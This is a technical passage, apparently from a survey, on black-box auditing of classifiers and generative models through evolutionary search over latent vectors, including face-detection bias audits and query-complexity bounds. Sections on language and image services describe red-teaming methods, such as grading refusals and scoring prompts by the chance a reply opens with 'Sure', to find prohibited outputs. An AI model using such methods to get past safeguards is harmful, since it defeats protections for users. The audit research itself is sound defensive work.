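After 800 samples, the search had found 724 missed faces, compared with 503 for random sampling. The detectors more often missed faces with darker skin and, to a lesser extent, older skin. Some of these misses may not be real failures, because the head could turn up to 145 degrees from the camera, and beyond 90 degrees the picture mostly shows the back of the head.

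A year later, McDuff, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Bias in Classifiers using Generative Models*, replaced the simulated head with a GAN that produces a face of a requested gender and one of four racial groups. Five people checked 400 of its images. The majority disagreed with the requested gender in only seven of them. The audit then tested IBM and SightEngine on two tasks, finding the face and naming its gender, with 400 images per trial. The score combined two terms:

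L = (1 − α) × failure + α × distance to the nearest earlier find

Here "failure" is 0 or 1, and α sets how strongly the search favours faces unlike those it has already found. The auditor can compute the second term without querying the service, so the score varies even when every reply is correct. The search found the most failures at α = 0.6, and McDuff and colleagues report almost 50% more failures than with random sampling.

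IBM's service missed 16.9% of Black faces and 4.0% of Northeast Asian ones. It got the gender wrong for 20.0% of Northeast Asian faces, compared with 8.3% of faces overall. SightEngine missed almost no faces and got the gender wrong in 2.8% of cases. McDuff and colleagues conclude that both services did significantly worse on African and South Asian faces. Their figures don't support this in general for South Asian faces, because SightEngine missed none of them and made fewer gender errors on them than on faces overall.

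These audits worked because failures were common and the search had few things to vary. At an error rate of 8%, finding the first failure takes about 12 queries, and the GAN had only eight combinations of race and gender. These results are not evidence that the same method would find a failure that occurs once in 10,000 faces.

Receiving only a label, without a confidence score, limits an auditor less when the goal is to measure an average. *Gender Slopes* (2020) altered the gender cues in pictures of faces and recorded how commercial services changed labels such as "nurse" and "scientist". The services returned a yes-or-no decision with a confidence score, and using the score made little difference to the results. Averaging over many pictures smooths out the coarse individual answers. Having only labels hinders a search more, because a search has to rank individual candidates.

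### Free text graded by a second model

A language model replies in text, which the auditor has to turn into a number. One way is to have a second language model grade the reply, for example from 0 for a complete refusal to 10 for full instructions for a crime. A refusal that still includes a useful detail might get a 3, and the search can build on the prompt that produced it. If the audited model answers nearly every prompt with the same refusal, nearly all the grades are 0, and they guide the search little better than a label alone would.

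The grader also makes mistakes. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is harmful, and the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000. Among 10,000 replies, it will flag about ten harmless ones and, at best, the one harmful one. The search increases the number of false positives, because a prompt whose harmless reply is wrongly flagged gets a high score, and the search then produces variants of that prompt. People, or at least a different grader, should therefore check the best-scoring replies before the auditor reports them.

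Token probabilities would give a finer score. A token is a word or piece of a word, and a log probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, as Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* explains. An auditor could score a prompt by the probability that the reply opens with "Sure" instead of "Sorry". That probability can rise from one in a million to one in a hundred while the visible reply is still a refusal. The score is imperfect because a reply that starts with "Sure" may still contain nothing harmful.

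### Token probabilities in late 2026

The most capable commercial language models mostly don't provide token probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers cannot request them unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model, and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that setting. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so they may provide token probabilities. But an auditor who uses the setting is testing the model without its reasoning, and the model may behave differently from the one most users get.

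Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software. The interface ignores requests for token probabilities, usually without an error message. It also ignores the random seed, so an auditor who sets a seed could wrongly believe that the run is repeatable. Anthropic offers this interface mainly for testing and comparing models, and the rules on that page do not cover its native interface.

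The evidence for Google's models comes from the company's developer forum, which is a weaker source than a published rule. In the thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a developer posting as J_Kvt asked why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no token probabilities when 2.5 Flash did. The reply was that this was intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models".

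An auditor of these models therefore often has to work from text alone, unless the provider agrees to give more. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the auditor can read every token probability directly, but can also compute gradients.

Access can also disappear during an audit. In the thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reported that requests for token probabilities had worked until that day and then produced an error. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user of OpenAI's service found that GPT-5.2 still returned the probability of the chosen token, but requests for two or more alternatives failed, while GPT-5.1 returned five. A search whose score depends on such a feature should have a fallback score that uses only the text.

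### Random answers, silent updates and cost

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and pass the next time. The auditor can repeat the prompt m times and average the results, which divides the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the average) by the square root of m. For a prompt that fails 20% of the time, the standard error is 0.40 with one query, 0.08 with 25 and 0.04 with 100.

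To rank prompts by failure rate, the auditor must run each one many times. Separating a 20% failure rate from a 30% one by two standard errors takes about 150 runs of each prompt. With 30 candidates per round, that is 4,500 queries per round of selection.

When an auditor repeats each prompt only a few times, the winning prompt appears to cause failures more often than it does. Suppose the model fails 20% of the time on each of 30 prompts, and the auditor tries each prompt five times. There is an 83% chance that at least one prompt produces three or more failures, an apparent failure rate of at least 60%. The auditor should spend a few repeats on every candidate and more on the leaders, then estimate the winner's failure rate using only new queries.

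Averaging doesn't help if the provider changes the model during the search. Scores from before and after the update describe different systems, and a survivor may keep its place because of a score the new version would no longer give. Rescoring the survivors every round, as in Barbalau and colleagues' pseudocode, would catch outdated scores. The auditor can also send the same few control prompts at regular intervals and stop to investigate if the results shift by more than chance would explain.

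Queries are often cheap. Vercel, a reseller, lists *Gemini 3.5 Flash* at $1.50 per million input tokens and $9 per million output tokens. At those rates, a 500-token prompt with a 300-token reply costs about a third of a cent, and 10,000 such queries cost around $35. Running each query 25 times would cost about $860, excluding the grader.

Rate limits can matter more. At 60 calls a minute, 10,000 queries take just under three hours and 250,000 take nearly three days. Providers may also set separate limits on replies that include token probabilities, the most useful kind. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a developer using a Gemini model got three such replies before receiving an error that the daily maximum for these requests had been reached.

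## What the generator must allow

A search can build on a near miss only if a small change to the latent vector produces a slightly different test input. This depends on the generator and on how much control the auditor has over it. If the test images come from a service that accepts only a text prompt, an evolution strategy gains little from an audited model that returns every class probability.

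### Six requirements

The auditor has to be able to set the generator's latent vector, because an evolution strategy has nothing to vary if the generator samples its own vectors and doesn't expose them.

The same vector must also give the same output every time. Otherwise, a vector that survives with a high score may produce an ordinary face in the next round. GANs and VAEs usually meet this requirement. Diffusion models make an image by removing random noise in many small steps, and they meet the requirement only with some samplers, the procedures that carry out those steps. A deterministic sampler uses chance only for the starting noise, which serves as the latent vector. A stochastic sampler adds fresh noise along the way, so one starting point can lead to many images. *Sample-Efficient Optimisation over the Outputs of Generative Models* (Willis, Duckworth and colleagues, 2025) replaces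 the stochastic sampler of Boltz-2, a model that predicts protein structures, with its deterministic equivalent to fix the link between vector and output. An auditor who runs the generator can instead keep the stochastic sampler and fix the random numbers it uses.

Nearby vectors should give similar outputs, because otherwise altered copies of a good vector score no better than fresh random ones. Willis and colleagues checked this on Flux, an image generator. For many pairs of generated images, they compared the angle between the latent vectors with the gap between the images' scores. The scores came from models that rate how well a picture fits its prompt. The typical gap shrank with the angle, even among vectors that lay far apart. Generated proteins showed the same pattern. The scores of an audited classifier may be less smooth, so this check is worth running on a few hundred pairs before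 a long search.

The generator must be able to produce the full range of inputs the audit covers. If it was trained only on passport photographs, no latent vector will yield a face in profile under a street lamp, however many queries the auditor makes.

The generator's outputs must stay valid wherever the search goes. *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (Zhao, Dua and Singh, 2017) searched near the latent vectors of real photographs for images that would change a church-or-tower classifier's answer. The search changed the answer from "church" to "tower" by sharpening roofs, narrowing buildings or turning a tree into a tower. In the last case, the image does contain a tower, so the classifier's new answer may well be right.

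Finally, the generator must be fast enough to produce all the samples the search needs. In *Trust-Region Noise Search for Black-Box Alignment of Diffusion and Flow Models*, Schweiger, Cremers and Ram (2026) took about 227 seconds to generate and score 400 images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open diffusion model, using 50 steps per image. That is 0.57 seconds per image. The average search by Barbalau and colleagues went through 263 faces in 0.12 seconds. The hardware and image sizes differed, but a GAN or VAE makes an image in a single pass, so a 50-step sampler will usually take far longer.

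### Five set-ups

| Set-up | Can the auditor set the vector? | Same vector, same output? | Nearby vectors, similar outputs? | Domain covered | Valid during the search? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator the auditor trains | Yes | Yes | Usually | Whatever the auditor's data contains | Near the range of the training vectors | Training, then very little per image |
| GAN with accessible intermediate layers | Yes, at several depths | Yes, with any extra noise fixed | Usually | The GAN's training data | Often, but mixtures can be ambiguous | Very little per image |
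| Open diffusion model with settable noise | Yes | Yes, with a deterministic sampler or fixed noise | Yes, on average | Often broad | Only if the noise stays typical | Many steps per image |
| Hosted service with an integer seed | No | For the same seed, if the service honours it and the model stays the same | No | Often broad, minus what filters block | Mostly, because the service draws typical noise | A fee and a wait per image |
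| Hosted service with prompts only | No | No | Only loosely, between similar prompts | Often broad, minus what filters block | Mostly, for the same reason | A fee and a wait per image, plus repeats |

An auditor who trains the generator has full control but has to collect the data. A ready-made GAN avoids that work, and an auditor with access to its inner layers can search there too. StyleGAN, a widely used GAN, converts the latent vector into a second vector, w, which it feeds to the layers that draw the image. The testing tool Mimicry searches over ways of mixing the w vectors of two images, an origin and a target. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, point out that Mimicry needs a generator that can produce an image of the target class on request. In their test on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces with labelled attributes,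 the generator could not take such requests and Mimicry failed. Mixed images can also be too ambiguous to be valid test inputs.

*EvoSeed* (Kotyan, Mao and Vargas, 2024) runs CMA-ES over the starting noise of an open diffusion model that generates CIFAR-10 images of a requested class. If the requested class is "cat", the search lowers the probability that the classifier gives to "cat" and stops when another class has the highest probability. Each search ran for at most 100 rounds of 28 candidates, or 2,800 images. Earlier work had found that noise vectors that cause errors lie throughout the noise space but mostly produce images that don't show the requested class. EvoSeed therefore limits how far each number in the noise vector may move from its starting value.

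With a limit of 0.1, EvoSeed fooled a standard classifier in 65.7% of 1,000 attempts, compared with 57.1% for random changes under the same limit. The classifier got 4.4% of the generator's images wrong without any search. The gap was wider for two classifiers trained to resist small pixel changes. EvoSeed fooled them in 81.8% and 83.3% of attempts, compared with 47.6% and 49.6% for random changes. If the images are valid, training against pixel changes gave these classifiers no protection against changes made through a generator. But Kotyan and colleagues take the requested class as the correct answer, so if the generator was asked for a cat and produced an image that looked like a dog, a classifier that answered "dog" would count as fooled.

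The comparison between EvoSeed and random search is also odd. Fréchet inception distance, a measure of image quality that rises as a set of generated images departs from real ones, was 32 without a search, 35 with EvoSeed and 127 with random changes. But random changes of at most 0.1 lengthen the noise vector by less than 0.2% and should leave the picture almost intact. The two searches may have differed in some way that the paper leaves out, so the result is weak evidence that CMA-ES beats random search here.

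Control over the generator's noise helps even if the audited model returns only a label. In *Decision Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models*, Wang (2026) edits an image by adding noise and then removing it. A random search selects the noise using only the audited model's yes-or-no answers, and repeated passes then make the edit gentler. Starting from an existing image also gives the auditor a known label, provided the edit doesn't change what the picture shows.

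### Why an integer seed is no substitute

Some services let the user send a whole number, the seed, along with the prompt. A pseudo-random number generator turns the seed into a long, fixed list of random-looking numbers, which becomes the starting noise. This procedure is meant to give unrelated lists for different seeds, even neighbouring ones such as 42 and 43.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 starts from 16,384 random numbers when it makes a 512 by 512 pixel image. Two unrelated noise vectors of that size lie about 181 units apart and almost at right angles. The noise vectors from seeds 42 and 43 are therefore about as far apart as those from seeds 42 and 9,000,000. If the auditor could edit the noise directly, a mutation with a standard deviation of 0.1 would move it by only about 13 units, and the new image would probably resemble the old one.

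Suppose seed 42 gives a face that the classifier almost gets wrong. An evolution strategy keeps 42 and tries 41, 43 and 45, but each of these gives an unrelated face. Crossover between two good seeds does no better, so the search amounts to random sampling that keeps the best result.

An auditor who can set only the seed, not the noise itself, may not lose much if the target is easy. Schweiger and colleagues searched the noise of Stable Diffusion 1.5 for images that score well on ImageReward, with 400 images per prompt. A single image scored −0.16 on average, the best of 400 random images scored 1.44, and the best from their search scored 1.62. Random sampling, which is all that a seed allows, achieved about 90% of the search's gain over a single image. The loss can be greater for rare targets. Willis and colleagues looked for long protein designs that pass a structural test. In a typical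 run of 200 attempts, random sampling found none and their search found seven.

A seed still lets an auditor repeat a result, at least until the provider updates the model, and make paired comparisons. If the auditor sends "a portrait of a nurse" and "a portrait of a surgeon" with the same seed, the noise is the same, so the difference between the pictures comes from the wording. Using the same few seeds for every candidate also makes a search over prompts less noisy. The auditor should first send the same prompt and seed twice and compare the images, because an interface may accept a seed but ignore it, as Anthropic's compatibility interface for language models does.

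An auditor who can only submit prompts cannot hold the generator's noise fixed. A prompt that produced a useful image once may not do so again, so the auditor has to score each prompt by averaging over several images. An evolutionary search can still swap words and phrases between prompts, but it can't refine a particular face.

### How far "no training data" goes

In principle, an audit does not need the audited model's training data. In experiments by Barbalau and colleagues, whether this held in practice depended on the generator. Their GAN produced unrealistic faces unless it was trained on the same images as the classifier. Their VAE still produced recognisable surprised and happy faces when trained on different images, and even when trained on a set without surprised or happy faces.

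The reason the GAN failed is unclear. The classifier's training images cannot affect how realistic a random GAN face looks. The separate image set may have been too small to train a good GAN. Alternatively, the GAN may have worked well on ordinary vectors, but the search moved towards unusual ones because the classifier had different training data. The paper's main text does not distinguish between these explanations. An auditor can do so by inspecting a few hundred faces generated from random vectors before the search starts. If these look right and the final faces don't, the search caused the problem.

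The VAE's success is encouraging but has limited support. The main text's evidence is a figure with four example faces per emotion for each condition, and the reader has to judge how real they look. FER 2013 is the only face collection that Barbalau and colleagues list, so the "different" images probably came from the same source. An outside auditor might have to use faces from other cameras, countries or decades.

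Zhao and colleagues' method needs no labels or gradients, but it does need unlabelled examples from the same distribution as the inputs under test. They train a GAN on these examples, along with an inverter, a network that finds the latent vector of a given image. The search starts from the latent vector of a real image and samples at random from a growing neighbourhood around it until the classifier's output changes. Suitable examples are easy to find for public photographs, but the developer may be the only party with examples of a hospital's scans or a bank's loan applications, in which case the auditor must again ask the developer for data.

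### Whether a finding describes the classifier or the generator

Barbalau and colleagues also ran their search on the Adult dataset, a table of census records. They audited a random forest that predicts with 85.1% accuracy whether a person's income is high or low. They trained the forest on half of the training records and a VAE on the other half. The VAE turned latent vectors of four numbers into complete records with 14 features, such as age, education and country of birth.

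Every high-income example the search produced was a man born in the United States. Barbalau and colleagues say that the low-income examples were people born in Mexico, and they suggest that the forest is biased towards classifying Mexicans as low earners. Their table only partly supports this, because one of its two low-income examples is a woman born in the United States.

The VAE could have produced this pattern without the forest. About 90% of the people in the Adult data were born in the United States, so ten records drawn at random would all describe US-born people about 35% of the time. A VAE can exaggerate the imbalance if it always picks the most probable country for each record, because it will then rarely pick a country with few people in the data. About 85% of the high earners in the data are men, so a generator that had learned the usual combinations of job, marital status and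 working hours would also tend to produce records of men.

The auditor can separate the two explanations by editing the records directly. For example, the auditor could change the country of birth from the United States to Mexico in 100 of the high-income examples, leave everything else alone and query the forest again. If 40 of the predictions drop to low income, the forest is using country of birth. If none do, the pattern probably came from the VAE. Editing sex takes slightly more care, because a married man's record also contains the word "Husband", which has to become "Wife". This method takes one query per edited record and doesn't use the generator.

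This test misses indirect effects. The forest may not use country of birth but still give lower scores to people in jobs that Mexican immigrants often hold. The auditor therefore also checks the generator on its own, by drawing 1,000 latent vectors at random, turning them into records and counting the US-born men before any selection. If 95% of the records are of US-born people, finding only US-born high earners is little evidence about the forest. The auditor could also train another VAE on a sample with equal numbers from each group and repeat the search. If the high earners are still all US-born men, the forest is the more likely cause. The paper's main text reports no control of this kind.

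The text experiment in the same paper avoids the problem. The audited model sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 85% accuracy. The search found that the model was over 95% confident that a sentence describing a film as well paced and "not that good" was positive, and that "the film is not that bad" was negative. Anyone can read these sentences and judge the answers, so a single confirmed failure is evidence about the audited model however the generator came to write it. A claim about what all the examples have in common still needs a control, because the generator has influenced every one of them.

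### How a search drifts out of range

Developers usually train a generator on latent vectors whose numbers follow a standard Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each number adds 1 to the squared length on average, so a vector of n numbers has a length of about √n. When n is large, the length varies little from one random vector to another. With 16,384 numbers, the length is about 128, and nearly every random vector has a length between 126 and 130.

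Adding random changes makes the vector longer. A mutation with a standard deviation of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the average squared size of each number. After k such mutations, the length is about

128 × √(1 + 0.25k)

This gives a vector length of 143 after one mutation, 157 after two, 169 after three and 181 after four. The generator was practically never trained on vectors of length 181, so it may not turn one into a sensible image. The search doesn't correct for this, because a distorted image that makes the classifier fail still gets a high score, and the next round copies its vector.

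Short vectors can leave the usual range as well. Barbalau and colleagues drew every starting number uniformly between −5 and 5, so 40% of the numbers lay beyond ±3, compared with 0.3% in a standard Gaussian. Vectors for the Adult income data had four numbers each, so 87% of the starting vectors contained at least one such extreme value. One high-income example in their table has a doctorate and an education score of 19. The education scale in the data ends at 16, so the search had probably reached a region where the VAE was unreliable.

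Weissl and colleagues tested for drift in GIFTbench, a tool that adds Gaussian noise to latent vectors round after round. They counted a vector as out of range if its squared length was greater than that of 99% of ordinary random vectors. In their experiments, GIFTbench ran for an average of 28 rounds on ImageNet photographs and nine on driving scenes. By then, with one of the tool's published settings, a vector was more likely than not to be out of range in both cases. GIFTbench clips each number to the range found in the starting vectors, but this hardly limits the length. The largest of 16,384 random numbers is usually around 4, so every number can grow a great deal before it reaches the limit. Clipping also distorts the distribution. A statistical test rejected normality within the first 5% of rounds for most settings.

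Weissl and colleagues were promoting their own method, although two of them, Riccio and Stocco, co-wrote the paper that introduced GIFTbench. The threshold in their test is also strict. A vector of 16,384 numbers fails once its length passes about 129.6, only 1% above normal, and its image may still look good. The test shows that vectors leave the training range early, but not how quickly the images become useless. Weissl and colleagues call the drift only a likely explanation for the poor images they saw.

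### Keeping the search in range

The simplest remedy is to rescale each new vector to its normal length. A vector of length 181 becomes usable again when the auditor multiplies every number by 128/181. Another option is to shrink the old vector while adding the new noise:

z′ = √(1 − s²) × z + s × noise

With s = 0.5, the new vector is 0.87 times the old one plus half of a fresh random vector. The average square of each number is still 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, so the vector's length stays near 128 after any number of mutations.

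Averaging causes the opposite error, because the average of two unrelated vectors has a length of only about 91. An optimiser that averages its best candidates, as CMA-ES does, can therefore drift towards vectors that are too short. Crossover that swaps numbers between two ordinary vectors leaves their lengths almost unchanged.

A vector needs the right length, but that alone doesn't make it resemble a random draw. A vector of 16,384 ones, for example, has a length of exactly 128. A long search can create subtler patterns like this, so the auditor should look at a sample of images during the search as well as at the end.

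EvoSeed instead limits the search to candidates close to one ordinary starting vector. Changing each number in the vector by at most 0.1 lengthens it by only about 0.5%, however long the search runs. But each search covers a tiny region, so the auditor needs many starting vectors to cover the domain.

With the trust-region search of Schweiger and colleagues, the auditor needs to control only the generator's starting noise. The search uses about a fifth of its budget on random noise vectors and keeps the best few as centres. It then tries new vectors around each centre by changing a random selection of the centre's numbers, within a box of limited size. The box becomes 1.5 times as wide after a run of improvements and shrinks by the same factor after a run of failures. After every round, the centres move to the best vectors found so far.

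They compared it with other searches on 200 prompts, with 400 scored images per prompt. The figures are average ImageReward scores for the best image:

| Search | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL-Lightning |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.44 | 1.54 |
| Small random steps from the best vector | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| Trust regions of fixed size | 1.60 | 1.64 |
| Trust regions of changing size | 1.62 | 1.66 |

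Diagonal CMA-ES was slightly ahead of Schweiger and colleagues' method on SDXL-Lightning, although they describe theirs as consistently better than all the others. Changing the size of the box added only 0.02 in each column, so most of the benefit came from searching around several good starting points.

Trust regions limit the size of each step but not the total distance travelled, because changes add up from one centre to the next. A test on generated molecules showed no sign of harm from this accumulation. Without a search, 88.3% of the molecules were chemically stable, compared with 84.2% with random search, 85.7% with trust regions and 68.0% with a gradient method. But the test searched vectors of only 291 numbers and did not run for thousands of rounds.

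Willis and colleagues avoid drift by building a smaller search space out of examples. The auditor chooses K ordinary latent vectors, z₁ to z_K, and the search looks only at mixtures of them:

z = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_Kz_K

The weights cannot be negative, and their squares must add up to 1. An equal mixture of two examples therefore uses weights of 0.71 instead of 0.5, which keeps the length near 128. Another formula converts the weights into K − 1 coordinates between 0 and 1, which any standard optimiser can search. With nine examples, the optimiser searches over eight numbers instead of 16,384.

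One test resembles an audit with a hidden failure. The image generator received only the prompt "A vehicle", while the score rewarded a specific type of vehicle with a particular attribute in a particular setting, so the optimiser had to find that target from the scores alone. The search beat random sampling with 3, 9 and 90 examples, but a version that mixed vectors without correcting their length did not.

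CMA-ES on the original noise produced only black images in this test, although diagonal CMA-ES had worked well for Schweiger and colleagues. The two studies used different generators and budgets, and the CMA-ES variants and settings may also have mattered. Before relying on CMA-ES on the original noise, an auditor should test it on a few prompts and inspect the images.

The examples also limit what the search can find. If none of the nine faces wears glasses, their mixtures may never do so. Mixing also reduces variety. For the prompt "A green colored rabbit.", mixtures of the two best images out of 100 scored 1.67 on average, compared with 1.01 for the best 100 of 200 random images, but their diversity, measured as the average dissimilarity between images, was 0.06 rather than 0.17. Searching around a few examples suits an auditor who wants to explore a suspected failure, for instance by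 starting from photographs on which the model is known to perform poorly. A technique called inversion finds the latent vectors of such existing images. For a broad audit, it is better to repeat the search with many different sets of examples.

### When the generator is the audited model

An auditor testing whether an image service will produce a prohibited picture can't switch to a more convenient generator. The provider decides whether the interface accepts noise, a seed or only a prompt, and whether the same request gives the same image. It may also rewrite prompts, block some outputs or update the model during the audit. If the auditor can't set the noise, they can't search over it, even if their own image grader scores every image.

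To run an evolutionary search over images, the auditor should ask for an interface that accepts a complete noise vector, uses a deterministic sampler and stays on one version of the model. The auditor also needs to know whether a filter has changed or withheld an image. If the provider doesn't want to offer this interface, it could run the auditor's search program on its own servers and return the images and scores.

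What counts as a failure depends on who can choose the noise. Suppose the search finds a prohibited picture using a noise vector of length 181. The public service draws its own noise vectors, which have a length of about 128, so ordinary users would never get that picture. A prohibited picture from a vector of normal length is more worrying, but the service will practically never draw that exact vector. The auditor should therefore send the same prompt with, for example, 1,000 new random vectors and count the prohibited pictures. If the developer has released the model's weights, anyone can choose the noise, and a prohibited picture is a failure whichever vector produced it.

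## How the number of queries grows with the search space

An auditor who can set the latent vector still needs queries to search the latent space, and the number needed depends largely on the vector's dimension. Without the gradient, the auditor must learn which way to move from scores alone, and each extra dimension adds another direction that might matter.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

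The finite-differences method estimates a gradient by changing each number slightly in turn, which takes d + 1 queries per step for a vector of d numbers. That is 513 queries for a latent vector of 512 numbers, the length StyleGAN uses, and 150,529 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. An auditor with the weights can use automatic differentiation instead. Nesterov notes in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (2011) that this computes the whole gradient with at most about four times the work of computing the function once, however many inputs it has.

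Random directions let the search start moving sooner. The auditor draws a vector u of standard Gaussian numbers and queries the score at two points, z + σu and z − σu, where σ is small. The difference divided by 2σ is the slope along u, and multiplying u by that slope gives an estimate of the gradient g:

ĝ = [S(z + σu) − S(z − σu)] / 2σ × u

A single estimate of this kind points mostly in the wrong direction, but the errors average out over many estimates if the score is locally linear, meaning that its slopes are constant near z. The i-th number of each estimate is then (g₁u₁ + g₂u₂ + …) × uᵢ. On average, uⱼ × uᵢ is 0 when j ≠ i and 1 when j = i, so only gᵢ remains. At each step, natural evolution strategies move the centre of a cloud of candidates along an average of these estimates.

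The accuracy of an average over n pairs follows from its length. Suppose the true gradient has length 1. The part of the estimate that lies along the gradient is an average of n squared Gaussian numbers, with a mean of 1 and a mean square of 1 + 2/n. Each of the d − 1 directions at right angles to the gradient adds a mean square of 1/n. The mean squared length of the estimate is therefore

1 + 2/n + (d − 1)/n = (n + d + 1)/n

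and the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the gradient is about

√(n / (n + d + 1))

A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

| Search space | Numbers (d) | Cosine with 50 pairs (100 queries) | Queries for a cosine of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtures of nine example vectors | 8 | 0.92 | about 6 |
| Latent vector of a small GAN | 100 | 0.58 | about 70 |
| StyleGAN latent vector | 512 | 0.30 | about 340 |
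| Pixels of a 48 by 48 grey-scale face | 2,304 | 0.15 | about 1,500 |
| Starting noise of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16,384 | 0.06 | about 11,000 |
| Pixels of a 224 by 224 colour image | 150,528 | 0.02 | about 100,000 |

With a cosine of 0.30, a small step along the estimate raises the score 30% as much as an equally long step along the gradient. Scores also curve, which limits how long a useful step can be. If the curvature is the same in every direction, the best step along the estimate gains 9% (the square of the cosine) as much as the best step along the gradient. Matching one gradient step then takes about 2(n + d + 1) queries, which is 1,100 for the StyleGAN vector and 300,000 for the image. For long vectors this total hardly depends on n, so the auditor can use as many pairs per round as the service will accept in parallel.

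By this measure, random directions need at least as many queries as finite differences. But a search that uses them can take a step after a few queries, so it may find a failure long before it could have estimated the gradient accurately. Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, cite work in which a natural evolution strategy fooled image classifiers with 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than pixel-by-pixel finite differences.

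### What a generator saves and what it hides

Searching a 512-number latent vector instead of the image's pixels cuts the number of queries needed to match one gradient step by a factor of about 270. This is the main reason a generator makes the search practical, although the actual reduction depends on how smoothly the score varies in each space. Zarzecki and Arabas report that AutoZOOM, an attack that compresses the space of possible pixel changes, reduced the number of queries by 93%. A diffusion model helps less, because it has 16,384 noise numbers to search and matching one gradient step still takes about 33,000 queries.

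However, the auditor can find only the failures that the generator can produce, and a small space can be easy to search but contain almost no failures. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, tested searches that could change just one pixel of an ImageNet photograph, which takes three numbers for the colour and two for the position. With up to 10,000 queries per image, the best search fooled the Inception v3 network on 7.5% of images and VGG-16 on about 11%. When the search could make small changes to the whole image on a coarse grid, it had to set thousands of numbers but fooled both networks more than 98% of the time.

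### Bounds for the whole search

The formula above covers a single step. Mathematicians have also worked out how many queries a complete search needs, mostly for convex functions. These are shaped like a bowl, so a search for the lowest point cannot get stuck in a local dip. (Maximising a fitness score is the same problem upside down.)

Nesterov and Spokoiny (2015), in *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions*, proved that random-direction methods usually need at most d times as many steps as standard gradient methods, where d is the number of dimensions. The bound is worse for functions with kinks, which include many neural networks. Nesterov's 2011 version guaranteed only a factor of d² for these functions when the search estimates each slope from two values. Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, reduced this to roughly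 d log d by shifting the point at random before each pair of queries, so that the pair is unlikely to land on a kink.

Duchi and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better in general. They considered convex functions of limited steepness whose values include random noise. If the search can query two points under the same noise, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of d/ε² pairs of queries, compared with 1/ε² gradients. If every query comes with fresh noise, it takes on the order of d²/ε² queries. For a vector of 512 numbers (d = 512), ignoring constants, that is about 500 times as many pairs as gradients in the first case and about 260,000 times as many queries as gradients in the second. Paired queries under the same noise are possible with a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same image, but not with a chatbot that samples its replies, unless the service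 lets the user fix the random seed.

Fresh noise in each answer increases the number of queries needed, even for short vectors. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) studies smooth functions that curve upwards everywhere at or above a fixed rate, which makes them especially easy to minimise. After T noisy queries, the error of any gradient-free method in d dimensions is still at least on the order of √(d/T), while noisy gradients reduce it in proportion to 1/T. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes 100 times as many queries but only ten times as many gradients. For broader classes of convex functions, *On the Complexity of Bandit and Derivative-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2012) raises the lower bound to √(d²/T).

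Exact scores do not remove the penalty either. Kerger (2026), in *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization*, shows that a deterministic search needs about d² exact values to get within a small multiple of 1/√d of the minimum, while a method that also receives gradients needs about d. Kerger credits the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol Pro with solving the problem and provides a version of the proof that the Lean proof checker has verified. The result does not cover evolution strategies, which are randomized. It also applies to extremely small errors, so it describes how the number of queries grows but not how many an audit would need.

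Many evolution strategies use only the ranking of the candidates, which carries less information than their scores, since comparing two candidates yields at most one bit. Even so, Jamieson and colleagues found that when scores are noisy, a method using only comparisons can reduce the error at the same rate in the number of queries, T, as the best possible method that sees the scores. Its error bound does grow faster with the number of dimensions, d. If each comparison is right with a fixed probability above one half, the error can shrink much faster, but cutting it by a fixed factor still takes a number of comparisons at least proportional to d. An audited model that returns only a label gives the search even less information than a ranking, because a near miss and a clear pass get the same label.

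### Why a search may need far fewer queries

These lower bounds apply to the hardest functions in each class. Jamieson and colleagues use bowl-shaped functions whose lowest point lies at an unknown corner of a d-dimensional cube, so the search has to determine each coordinate separately. An audit's score may instead depend mainly on a few factors, such as head tilt, lighting and smile.

The effective dimension, r, is the number of directions that affect the score. Errors in the other d − r directions do not change the score, so the relevant measure of accuracy is the cosine within the r directions, which is about √(n/(n + r + 1)). With r = 10 and n = 50 pairs, this cosine is 0.91, whether the full vector has 512 numbers or 150,528. The auditor doesn't need to know which directions affect the score.

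With 50 pairs, the part of the estimate at right angles to the gradient is about three times as long as the useful part for 512 numbers and 55 times as long for the image. This wasted movement can push a latent vector out of its normal range or use up a limit on how much an image may change.

Searches often need fewer queries in practice than the bounds suggest. In one experiment by Roith and colleagues, the best method took an average of 494 queries to make a classifier give a chosen wrong label to a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers. A single finite-difference gradient would have taken six times as many. A low effective dimension would explain this, but so would the stopping rule. An attack can stop as soon as the label changes, while the bounds apply to getting close to the best possible score.

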